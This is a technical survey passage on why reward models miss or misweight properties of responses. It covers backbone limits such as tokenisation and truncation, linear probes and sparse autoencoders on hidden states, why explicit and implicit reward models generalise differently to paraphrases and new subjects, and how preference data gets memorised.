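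A reward model's blind spots may not all come from its backbone. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) finds that PickScore tracks aesthetic appeal far more than fidelity to the prompt, and attributes this partly to CLIP and partly to annotators who gave an open-ended verdict on each pair. HPSv3 has a stronger backbone and does much better on position, but it also had more training data. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its reward model uses HPSv3's data with a different backbone. Policies trained with the two reward models produced different kinds of artefact.

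These weaknesses also affect which images a system selects. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) collected human ratings of how well images matched their prompts. It compared PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward with VQAScore, the probability a question-answering model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. Picking the best of a few images by VQAScore raised the human ratings two to three times as much as picking by the other three scores.

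### A linear head trained on altered captions

With a stronger backbone, the choice of layer and training pairs can matter more than information missing from the backbone. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models without human preference labels. The chosen response was a caption from the web, and the rejected one was usually an altered copy, so "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other alterations shuffled the sentences or spliced in part of another caption. The head on the 2-billion-parameter model had 2,048 weights, which were applied to the average hidden state over the response's tokens.

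Labelled data was used only to choose which layer the head reads. The best layer was always before the last, by 4 layers in the smallest model and 12 in the largest. On the 4-billion-parameter model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench.

The earlier layer improved accuracy on some judgements but reduced it on others. On VL-RewardBench, a second test, it raised accuracy at spotting hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the image) from 70.0% to 77.4%. Overall accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 68.0%, which implies that accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from about 60% to 54%. The last layer computes its states from earlier ones, so it has no extra information about the image, but the choice of layer changes which features a weighted sum can extract.

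The choice of training pairs can also change what a head is good at judging while barely changing its score on a benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues measured how much each alteration lowered CLIP's score for the caption. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, but on VL-RewardBench one led by 6.4 points on hallucinations and the other by 6.6 points on reasoning.

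A benchmark checks only the sign of u·(h₁ − h₂) on its own pairs. Two quite different weight vectors, learned from different alterations, can give the same sign on most of those pairs but different signs on pairs outside the benchmark.

Li, Fan and colleagues then trained a head on the policy's own outputs. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and labelled them with automatic checks, such as whether a caption mentioned an object absent from the image. The training set had 3,462 pairs, each with one response that passed and one that failed. When the head chose among 16 captions, its choices mentioned an absent object less often than the policy's default captions did, by 5.1 percentage points. Heads trained on altered captions had given no such improvement. However, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%.

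The labels and the final measurement used the same object check, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. A version that never trained on one of the two caption sets still improved by 4.1 points on that set. The backbone was frozen throughout, so it must already have encoded something about these mistakes that the earlier heads did not use.

### Spelling and cut-off text

The nearest equivalent in text is spelling. A language model receives "strawberry" as one or a few numbered tokens that don't show its letters. To judge a rhyme or count the r's, a reward model's backbone must have learned how its tokens are spelled from text that reveals it. The input still contains this information, because each token number corresponds to a fixed spelling. A backbone that hasn't learned the spellings can learn them with more training, and a prompt can avoid the problem by separating the letters.

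A backbone cannot encode a difference that preprocessing deletes before the network runs. CLIP's tokenizer converts text to lower case, so "a drawing of Turkey" and "a drawing of turkey" reach the encoder as the same tokens. No head on CLIP's text vector can score them differently.

Length limits also remove any difference that comes after the cutoff. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, while the captions in Li, Fan and colleagues' study averaged 150 words. In 43% of their pairs, the alteration came after the limit, so CLIP gave both captions the same score. The quarter of pairs with the smallest drops in score came from this group. Those alterations were therefore not necessarily subtle, and the two heads may have specialised partly because their training pairs had errors in different parts of the caption.

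A text reward model that reads only the first 4,096 tokens cannot distinguish two long proofs that first differ at token 5,000. It gives both proofs the same reward, so the pair cannot train the head or the backbone. To rank the proofs, the model needs a longer input limit or has to read them in parts.

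## What do probes find inside language models and reward models?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden states to test whether those states encode some property, such as whether an answer is correct. They run labelled texts through the network without changing its weights and save the hidden states from one layer. They fit the classifier to some of the saved states and measure its accuracy on the rest. Most probes use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state h into a probability, σ(w·h + c).

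For preference pairs, the probe's input is the difference between two hidden states. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) labels each difference h_chosen − h_rejected as 1 and adds a sign-reversed copy labelled 0. With both copies, the best value of the bias c is zero, and the loss on each pair becomes −ln σ(w·(h_chosen − h_rejected)), which is the Bradley-Terry loss. A linear preference probe on the final layer is therefore equivalent to a linear reward head on a frozen backbone, and its accuracy on unseen pairs estimates how well such a head can do when trained on the same number of labels.

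### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that a property is available in the hidden states but, as Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model uses the property. Suppose the first coordinate of h records an answer's warmth and the second its accuracy, and the reward head has weights u = (1, 0). A probe with weights w = (0, 1) reads accuracy perfectly, but the reward depends only on warmth.

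A probe can memorise labels, so high accuracy needs checking before it counts as evidence that a property is even available in the network's representations. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word recurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. If it predicts them nearly as well as it predicts the real property, its accuracy on that property is weak evidence about how the network encodes it.

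A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the property. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the median length was 1,211 words for texts labelled as good reasoning and 453 for those labelled as bad, so a probe could separate them by length alone. Researchers therefore compare a probe with a classifier that uses only simple features of the text.

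To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers remove it and see what changes. If w has length 1, the edited state h − (w·h)w has no component along w. In the final layer, this edit changes a linear reward by −(w·h)(u·w), which is zero when u and w are perpendicular, as in the example above. In an earlier layer, the rest of the network has to run again on the edited state. If the reward then stays the same, the model may still use the property, because other coordinates can hold a second copy of it.

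### What is readable before preference training

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained linear preference probes on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The probes were about 75–80% accurate on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers, and 58–62% accurate on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Probes on preference-trained versions of the same models usually differed in accuracy by less than 3 points, so most of the information the probes detected was already present after pretraining.

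The limit that noisy labels set on accuracy can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree, so the HH-RLHF result may be further from that limit than the paper suggests. The paper bases its estimate on annotators agreeing on only about 63% of pairs. If each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.63 when q is about 0.755. A perfect predictor would then be right about 75.5% of the time. If the disagreement instead comes from a mixture of clear-cut pairs and pure coin flips, the limit is 63%. One reward model tested in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) scored 73.9% on harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, so the limit is well above 62%, at least on those pairs.

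*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) got similar results on HH-RLHF with another frozen model, 61.5% for a linear probe and 64.9% for a small nonlinear network. Its first version reported 95.2%, but correcting the evaluation lowered that figure.

Mathematical correctness is easier to read from a model's hidden states than human preference is. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt 3,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They averaged the hidden states over each solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. The classifier was about 80% accurate at every layer. The model solves a little under half of such problems, so always predicting "incorrect" would be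 about 53% accurate.

Probes on the first layers do as well as probes on the last, even though the first layers have done very little computation. This suggests that part of the signal may be simple, such as the difficulty of the problem or the length of the solution. Best-of-n is a stricter test because all the candidates answer the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty.

Guo and colleagues built a reward model called SWIFT for this purpose. At each token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and computes two weighted sums from it. One is a reward r_t, and the other passes through σ to give a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score for the whole solution is

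R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

Its training data contained 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight solutions to each, labelled only as correct or incorrect. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B when each scorer picks the best of 64 solutions. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Scorer | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | – | 47.2% | 80.4% |
| Skywork-Reward | 7.5 billion | 53.4% | 89.2% |
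| EurusRM, fine-tuned on the same solutions | 7.1 billion | 50.2% | 91.0% |
| SWIFT | 270,000 | 62.6% | 90.6% |

EurusRM, an ordinary reward model, was trained on the same solutions as SWIFT, so the training data alone can't explain SWIFT's lead on MATH. SWIFT reads the policy's own hidden states at every layer and token, while EurusRM reads the finished text with a different backbone. The experiment shows that a nearly linear model can extract a useful signal about correctness from a language model that wasn't trained as a judge, but it doesn't show which of the differences between SWIFT and EurusRM matters.

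### A few coordinates that carry the signal

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked how many coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons, such a signal needs. Their probe, a two-layer network, reads the hidden state before the model starts its answer and predicts whether the answer will be correct. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the neurons.

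They also tested whether the model depends on these neurons. Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, solved 75.2% of 500 MATH problems. The researchers then set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero, testing four layers separately. Accuracy fell to 20.3% on average when they zeroed the neurons most important to the probe. It was 74.6% with random neurons and 76.4% with neurons selected using a probe trained to predict the next token. On two tests of factual recall, zeroing the original probe's neurons changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

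The neurons matter for mathematical reasoning, but the model may not use them to estimate its chances of success. Some coordinates of the hidden state have unusually large values, and zeroing them can impair the model broadly. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou say that overlap between these coordinates and the neurons is a possible confound they have not ruled out. The recall tests also need only short answers, so an early disturbance has less room to grow.

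Two models trained from the same Qwen base by different reinforcement learning methods had their most important neurons in many of the same positions, far more than chance would produce. The models seem to have partly inherited the location of this information from the base model.

### Errors that probes fail to locate

Probes that detect wrong answers can fail to identify what went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics. They sampled new continuations from many points in each wrong solution to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some solutions it could from every point they checked, but in others it could only until a single step, after which almost no continuation succeeded.

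A probe trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether the final answer was correct scored a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model rechecked its work, did so 77–78% of the time. The hidden states therefore added only 3 or 4 percentage points.

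On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions that contained a fatal step and 47% of those that had stayed recoverable throughout. A second probe used the same hidden states, but its training labels were based on how often the sampled continuations succeeded, and it ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The hidden states therefore contain information that separates the groups, and a probe's training determines how it uses that information. The two probes differed in more than their labels, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal.

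Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the 4-billion-parameter model to find the fatal step itself, which neither earlier probe was built to do. They compared it with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. The probe failed to beat the rule in all ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the states probably contain some information about the step's location. The labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, and the researchers think this noise is the main obstacle.

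### Following a reward through the layers

Reward models offer something that other language models don't, a single direction u that determines the output. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a set of tools around it. In a transformer, the hidden state is a running total. It starts as the token's initial vector e, and each layer l adds the output a_l of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output m_l of a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. If u absorbs the final rescaling step, the reward splits into

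r = u·e + Σ_l (u·a_l + u·m_l) + b.

Each term is one component's contribution. Taking the product of u and the running total after any layer gives a provisional reward at that depth. A third tool measures a component's causal effect. It runs the model on the preferred response, replaces that component's output with its output from the rejected response, and records how much the reward changes.

Nadaf applied these tools to two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the Skywork model in the table above and ArmoRM, which scores 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. On about 695 pairs from RewardBench, the provisional gap between the two responses in Skywork first reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of pair, and the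 point varied much more from one pair to the next.

A late figure means that the information does not lie along u in earlier layers, though the backbone may already contain it. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, a preference probe on Qwen3 0.6B, with a separate direction fitted at each layer, was most accurate around layer 15.

Nadaf also compared u with directions for six concepts, each extracted from contrasting texts. In Skywork, agreement had the highest cosine with u, at 0.34, followed by verbosity at 0.32. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so these values are far above chance. But confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25) also had positive cosines, although they are near opposites. The six directions probably share some component unrelated to the concepts they are named after.

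Adding a concept's direction to the hidden state raised Skywork's reward linearly, by 1.00 per unit for agreement. This test adds little evidence beyond the cosines, because for all six concepts the slope is 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine. A linear head would produce this nearly constant ratio if the added vector reached it almost unchanged.

Swapping components gave different results from measuring their contributions. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three feed-forward blocks contributed the most to the reward gap (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9), but swapping them had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward block changed the reward by 30.3. Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and causal effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

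Each model's average comes from just three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, so the exact values are weak evidence. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can compensate for a late block, while everything later depends on the early ones. The size of the early effect also casts some doubt on the method. A change of 30.3 is nearly five times the average reward gap between two responses on helpfulness pairs, so the swap may have produced hidden states that no real text would. The result is still a good reason not to treat a component's contribution as evidence that the reward depends on it.

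### Breaking hidden states into features

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. This network learns to approximate each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where most of the strengths f_i are zero. Researchers guess what a direction d_i represents by looking at the texts that activate it. In the final layer, each unit of f_i adds u·d_i to the reward, where u is the reward head's weight vector.

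*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied this method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the older language model GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. The study trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features in each. It used a fast approximation on the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps to shortlist the 300 features that seemed to affect the reward most. It then removed these features one at a time and reran the model to measure their actual effects.

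Several features that lowered the reward were easy to describe. One responded to "I don't know", and removing that feature raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others responded to repeated text and to parts of web addresses. Some features that raised the reward responded to polite exchanges, and others to conceding that the user is right. Adding such phrases to plain factual answers raised their rewards but did not make the answers better.

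Removing the features usually closed only part of the gap. Features for lists of famous names and films also looked important, but editing the text based on them did not change the reward as expected. The autoencoders for later layers were harder to interpret and rebuilt the hidden states less accurately.

A reader of the study counted phrases in the training data and found a likely source for two of the habits. Among pairs where only one response contained "https://", annotators had rejected that response 940 times and chosen it 199 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. Penalizing links therefore agrees with the annotators on 83% of the pairs it affects, and penalizing admissions of ignorance agrees with them on 58%. The model could clearly detect both phrases, but it learned from the data to penalize them across the board, even when a link or an honest admission is the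 best answer.

GPT-J is weak by current standards, but newer reward models contain similar features. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found 32 safety-related features in reward models built on Llama 3.2 and used them to score the training pairs. Dropping the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores and retraining raised safety accuracy on RewardBench from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Dropping a random 4% instead gave 93.0% and 94.3%. The 4% share was the best of five tested, so these results may slightly overstate the gain.

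Autoencoder features can also reveal information that a probe on the original states misses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reworded responses without changing their meaning until a reward model reversed its preference. On a recent Skywork model, a classifier using averaged hidden states could barely distinguish the reworded harmlessness pairs from the originals, with 50.9% accuracy. The same classifier reached 94.6% using averaged autoencoder features. That accuracy fell to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording, so part of the original result came from recognising one rewriter's style. The autoencoder also processes each token before averaging, which may preserve details that are lost when the raw states are averaged.

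Other projects use autoencoder features to correct rewards, as *SteerRM* does for formatting. How much each feature affects the reward can also be estimated without access to hidden states. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label dialogues for 19 features and fitted a reward model's scores to those labels. After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than otherwise similar harmful text, and it still scored eloquent text 0.81 points higher than plain text. This approach covers only the features chosen for labeling.

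### What probing establishes about each kind of blind spot

Probes give stronger evidence that a backbone encodes a property than that it lacks one. If a probe with proper controls can recover a property, the backbone encodes it. If the probe fails, the property may still be encoded in another layer, at another token, or in a form the probe cannot detect. The labels may also be too noisy. The evidence that a property is missing is stronger when several kinds of probe fail on one backbone but succeed on another with the same texts and labels.

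Researchers can find content that is present but not linearly readable by comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the same hidden states. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, a small nonlinear network scored only 3.4 points higher than the linear probe on HH-RLHF. The gap could be much larger than this average for a particular property, such as whether a reply's tone matches the question's, so each property needs its own comparison.

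Probes give the clearest evidence about wrong weights in the reward head. In the refund example, if a linear probe on the final hidden state could tell right dates from wrong ones, that would show that a different weight vector u could have used the information. If the probe succeeds only at an earlier layer, retraining the head may not help, because the later layers may have discarded the information or stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

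## Why does a learned preference carry over to some new responses and not others?

A training pair records only which of two responses was preferred, but training on it also changes the rewards of responses that aren't in the data. Razin and colleagues worked out how large those changes are. They also compared two ways of computing a reward from the same language model and found that they carry a preference over to other responses quite differently.

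### How one pair changes the reward of an unseen response

With a frozen backbone, each training step adds η(1 − p)(h_chosen − h_rejected) to u, so the reward of an unseen response with hidden state h_new changes by

Δr = η(1 − p) · h_new·(h_chosen − h_rejected).

The words of a new response affect its reward only through its state, h_new. Learning the preference raises that reward if h_new has a larger dot product with the chosen state than with the rejected one, and lowers it if the dot product is smaller. If h_new is perpendicular to the difference between the two states, the reward does not change, as with the invented citations earlier.

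Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the first for how directly a reply answers the question and the second for how formal it is. The chosen reply is at (2, 1) and the rejected one is at (−1, 1), so the difference is (3, 0). If η(1 − p) is 0.1, the step adds (0.3, 0) to u. This raises the reward of an unseen reply at (2, −1), which is direct and casual, by 0.6, even if it shares no words with the chosen reply. The reward of a reply at (0, 2), which is formal but neither direct nor evasive, stays the same.

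When the backbone is trained too, the formula has extra terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues therefore derived their theory for fixed hidden states, but in their experiments they trained every weight to see whether the same pattern would appear.

### Rewards without a head

A model that scores responses with a head is an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no head and uses the language model's own probabilities:

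r = β ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability assigned by a copy saved before training, and β is a fixed scaling factor. A response has a positive reward if training has made it more probable. With β = 0.1, a response whose probability has doubled has a reward of about 0.07.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The trained chatbot can also judge responses, which makes it an implicit reward model. Researchers also split these implicit rewards into a score for each token and use them in reinforcement learning (*Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, 2026). But in 2024, Lin, Seto and colleagues found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that implicit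 models do worse than explicit ones on unfamiliar data. This was puzzling because both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

Razin and colleagues begin their explanation with the output matrix. An explicit reward model has one weight vector u for all responses, while a language model has a separate one for every token in its vocabulary. A training step on the language model mainly changes the vectors of the tokens in the training pair.

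One-word replies show the effect most simply. Suppose "yes" is the chosen reply and "no" the rejected one, and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. For fixed hidden states, the implicit rewards of replies to that prompt change as follows, in units of a positive constant:

| Reply | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | +0.6 |
| no (rejected) | −1.4 |
| certainly | −0.4 |
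| never | −0.4 |

Suppose a training step raises the probability of "yes" by more than it lowers the probability of "no". Because probabilities must sum to one, other words become less likely. The reward for "certainly" therefore falls, even though it means nearly the same as "yes", and the reward for "never" falls by the same amount. The step does nothing to rank agreement above disagreement in words it didn't train on.

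For longer replies, the change in a new reply's reward is a sum over every pairing of one of its tokens with a token in a training reply. If the new reply's hidden states resemble those of the chosen reply, matching tokens raise its reward, but different tokens can lower it. This is especially so when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training on a good reply can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

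### What a theorem guarantees for each kind

Razin and colleagues prove this under restrictive assumptions. Hidden states are fixed, every training response is a single token, and each kind of model can fit all the training pairs. Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the test pairs contain only tokens that never appeared as training responses.

Under these conditions, the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50%, however long it trains. Training never changes the weight vectors of the unseen tokens, so every test pair ends in a tie, whatever the hidden states are.

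The explicit model's accuracy depends on the backbone. Let u* be the shortest vector for which u*·(h_chosen − h_rejected) is at least 1 on every training pair. As training continues, the direction of u approaches that of u*, so after enough steps the model ranks every test pair that u* ranks in the same order, whether or not that order is correct. The theorem therefore guarantees good generalisation only where the backbone represents new responses in a way that lets u* rank them correctly.

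### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The first experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen replies that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On the original replies, both kinds were right every time, including on 40 new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

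The implicit models' accuracy of 2% is far below the 50% in the theorem, so they had reversed the preference. The equation for longer replies allows this, but the wording may also have contributed, because the paraphrased agreements begin with "My" and so do half of the disagreements in the training set ("My judgement: no"). There were only two paraphrases on each side, so the evidence that the preference failed to transfer is stronger than the evidence that it reversed completely.

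Razin and colleagues also computed u* from the hidden states of the language models before any preference training. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the others, so the structure that carried the preference from "yes" to "certainly" was already in the backbone.

A second experiment used six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat comparisons, or 1,000 from RewardMATH, which pairs right and wrong solutions to math problems. The table gives average accuracy over the six models and three runs of each.

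| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | the same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| | the same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| | the same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
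| | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

When the subject stayed the same and only the wording changed, the explicit models did better, by the widest margin on RewardBench math after training on RewardMATH. Paraphrasing still lowered their performance on UltraFeedback by 6.5 points, and *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models on 28 kinds of altered input, reports similar drops.

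Explicit models trained on chat lost their advantage on RewardBench math, where they were close to guessing and the implicit models reached 74%. The formula for Δr may explain the explicit models' low accuracy, since a difference between two chat replies may have little to do with what separates a right proof from a wrong one. It doesn't explain why the implicit models did so much better, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. The training sets were tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for reward models trained on millions of pairs.

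Two other differences between explicit and implicit reward models could have caused the gap. An explicit model uses only the last token's hidden state, while an implicit one uses the state at every token, and only the implicit reward includes a reference model. Neither is a likely cause, because in tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the gap remained when the explicit head used the average over all the response's tokens, and also when the implicit reward left out the reference model.

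The researchers also trained judges that read the question and answer, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These judges behaved much like reward heads, scoring 66.7% on the paraphrased pairs after training on UltraFeedback. Although such a judge has no separate head, its reward always comes from the same output token, so the wording of the response affects the reward mainly through the hidden state. The experiment did not include judges that were prompted but not trained.

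### Judging an answer without being able to write it

Another common explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models is that their task is harder. Training raises the probability of good responses, so it seems the model must learn to write them as well as recognise them.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones without becoming likely to generate correct ones. It can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that factor is about 148. A model that originally produced a correct response once in a billion attempts could therefore rank all responses correctly and still produce a correct one less than once in six million attempts.

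One experiment tested whether implicit reward models generalize worse than explicit ones because they must also learn to generate good responses. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model as each type of reward model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When the implicit model had to produce routes itself, none was valid. Since it could judge routes accurately without being able to generate them, the need to generate can't explain the gap between the two types in general.

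### A preference also spreads to bad neighbours

In the two-coordinate example, a direct reply at (2, −1) gained 0.6. Suppose this reply gives the right date for a refund, and a second, equally direct reply gives the wrong date. If the backbone places the second reply at (1.9, −1), that reply gains 0.57. The training step has raised both rewards but changed the gap between them by only 0.03.

An explicit reward model extends a learned preference to a paraphrase because the backbone places the paraphrase near the original response. A plausible mistake in the same place gets almost the same benefit, because nothing in the formula depends on whether the new response is good. Carrying preferences over to nearby responses helps the reward model when the backbone places "certainly" close to "yes", but not when it places 22:40 close to 23:10.

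Results on code, where Xie and colleagues found many of the closest pairs, give some evidence for this. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, explicit models trained on chat gave the two programs in a pair rewards that differed by 0.41 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.01 for pairs of chat replies. The implicit models' rewards for code differed by even less (0.32), but they ranked more of the pairs correctly than the explicit models did. This fits the idea that sensitivity to individual tokens helps when a single token determines which response is better, though the experiment did not test that directly.

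### Could the preference data be to blame instead?

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trace several flaws in reward models to their training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B as a reward model 25 times on overlapping subsets of the same preference pairs, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on the pair assign to the annotator's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.55, which means that the models trained on the pair have mostly memorised it.

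In PRISM, a dataset in which people from 38 countries rated answers from 21 chatbots, the strongest predictor of the score among the features tested was which chatbots had written the two responses. The reward models favoured the style of well-liked chatbots and memorised many of the cases where a less popular one had won. The pattern is not limited to PRISM. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that the scores of leading reward models also vary with how typical a response is of particular model families.

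In the second collection, one model had written every response, so the reward models could not rely on differences in style between models. The scores were high for annotators with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics. They conclude that the reward models had learned a pattern created by how the data were collected.

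Response length predicted the models' success more strongly on unseen pairs than on training pairs. The models learned "longer is better" as a general rule and memorised exceptions, such as training pairs in which a one-word answer was preferred. They had no memorised exceptions for new responses, so they relied on the rule.

The researchers point out that these are associations. The design also encouraged memorisation, because they trained for three passes through the data although accuracy was best after one (65% against 63% on PRISM). Repeating the study with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but that model was from the same Llama family.

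A DPO experiment in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It kept the prompts and the quality difference within pairs fixed, but took the responses either from a single pair of models or from a larger pool ranked by a judge. Reward accuracy differed by about 27% between the two setups, which suggests that a model trained on the single pair partly learns to recognize which of the two models wrote a response.

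The data clearly matter but cannot be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same pairs and from the same starting models, yet the two kinds still differed by 11 points in accuracy on paraphrases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares base models without using any preference data and finds biases like those of reward models.

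The two causes also work together. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* notes that a limited set of preferences cannot distinguish the true reward from wrong ones that fit equally well. When several rewards fit, the geometry of the hidden states helps determine which one the head learns.

Suppose that in every training pair the chosen response is both longer and more accurate. In backbone A, the difference between the hidden states is (4, 1), with length first and accuracy second. The shortest vector that gives this difference a score of 1 is u* = (4/17, 1/17), which puts four times as much weight on length as on accuracy. For a short accurate response and a long wrong one, the difference is (−4, 1), so the accurate response scores 0.88 lower.

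Backbone B represents accuracy more strongly, so the same training pairs have a difference of (1, 4) and u* = (1/17, 4/17). For the new comparison, the difference is (−1, 4), and the accurate response scores 0.88 higher. The two cases use the same preference data and differ only in the backbone.

Better data would also have fixed the problem. If backbone A's training set included one pair in which the short accurate response won, u* would become (0, 1), which ignores length and ranks both comparisons correctly. This works because the backbone has a coordinate for accuracy. Without one, the extra pair would contradict the others.

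Sometimes neither a better backbone nor more labels can help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Any set of three different rewards contradicts the majority on at least one pair. Giving all three responses the same reward minimizes the average loss, at ln 2, or 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a predictor that outputs the true proportions for each pair.

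## Does fine-tuning the whole backbone remove what it missed?

Developers can try to overcome the limits of a frozen backbone by training it too, so that it can learn whatever features the head needs. Most already do this, and it usually raises accuracy on pairs that resemble the training data. It is harder to establish whether this training supplies features the backbone lacked. Much of the careful evidence comes from transfer learning, the study of how a network trained on one task adapts to another.

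### How a random head distorts good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues adapted pretrained image networks to new classification tasks, then tested them on images like those in the training set and on unfamiliar ones. For example, they trained one network on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings.

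| What they trained | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All weights, from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

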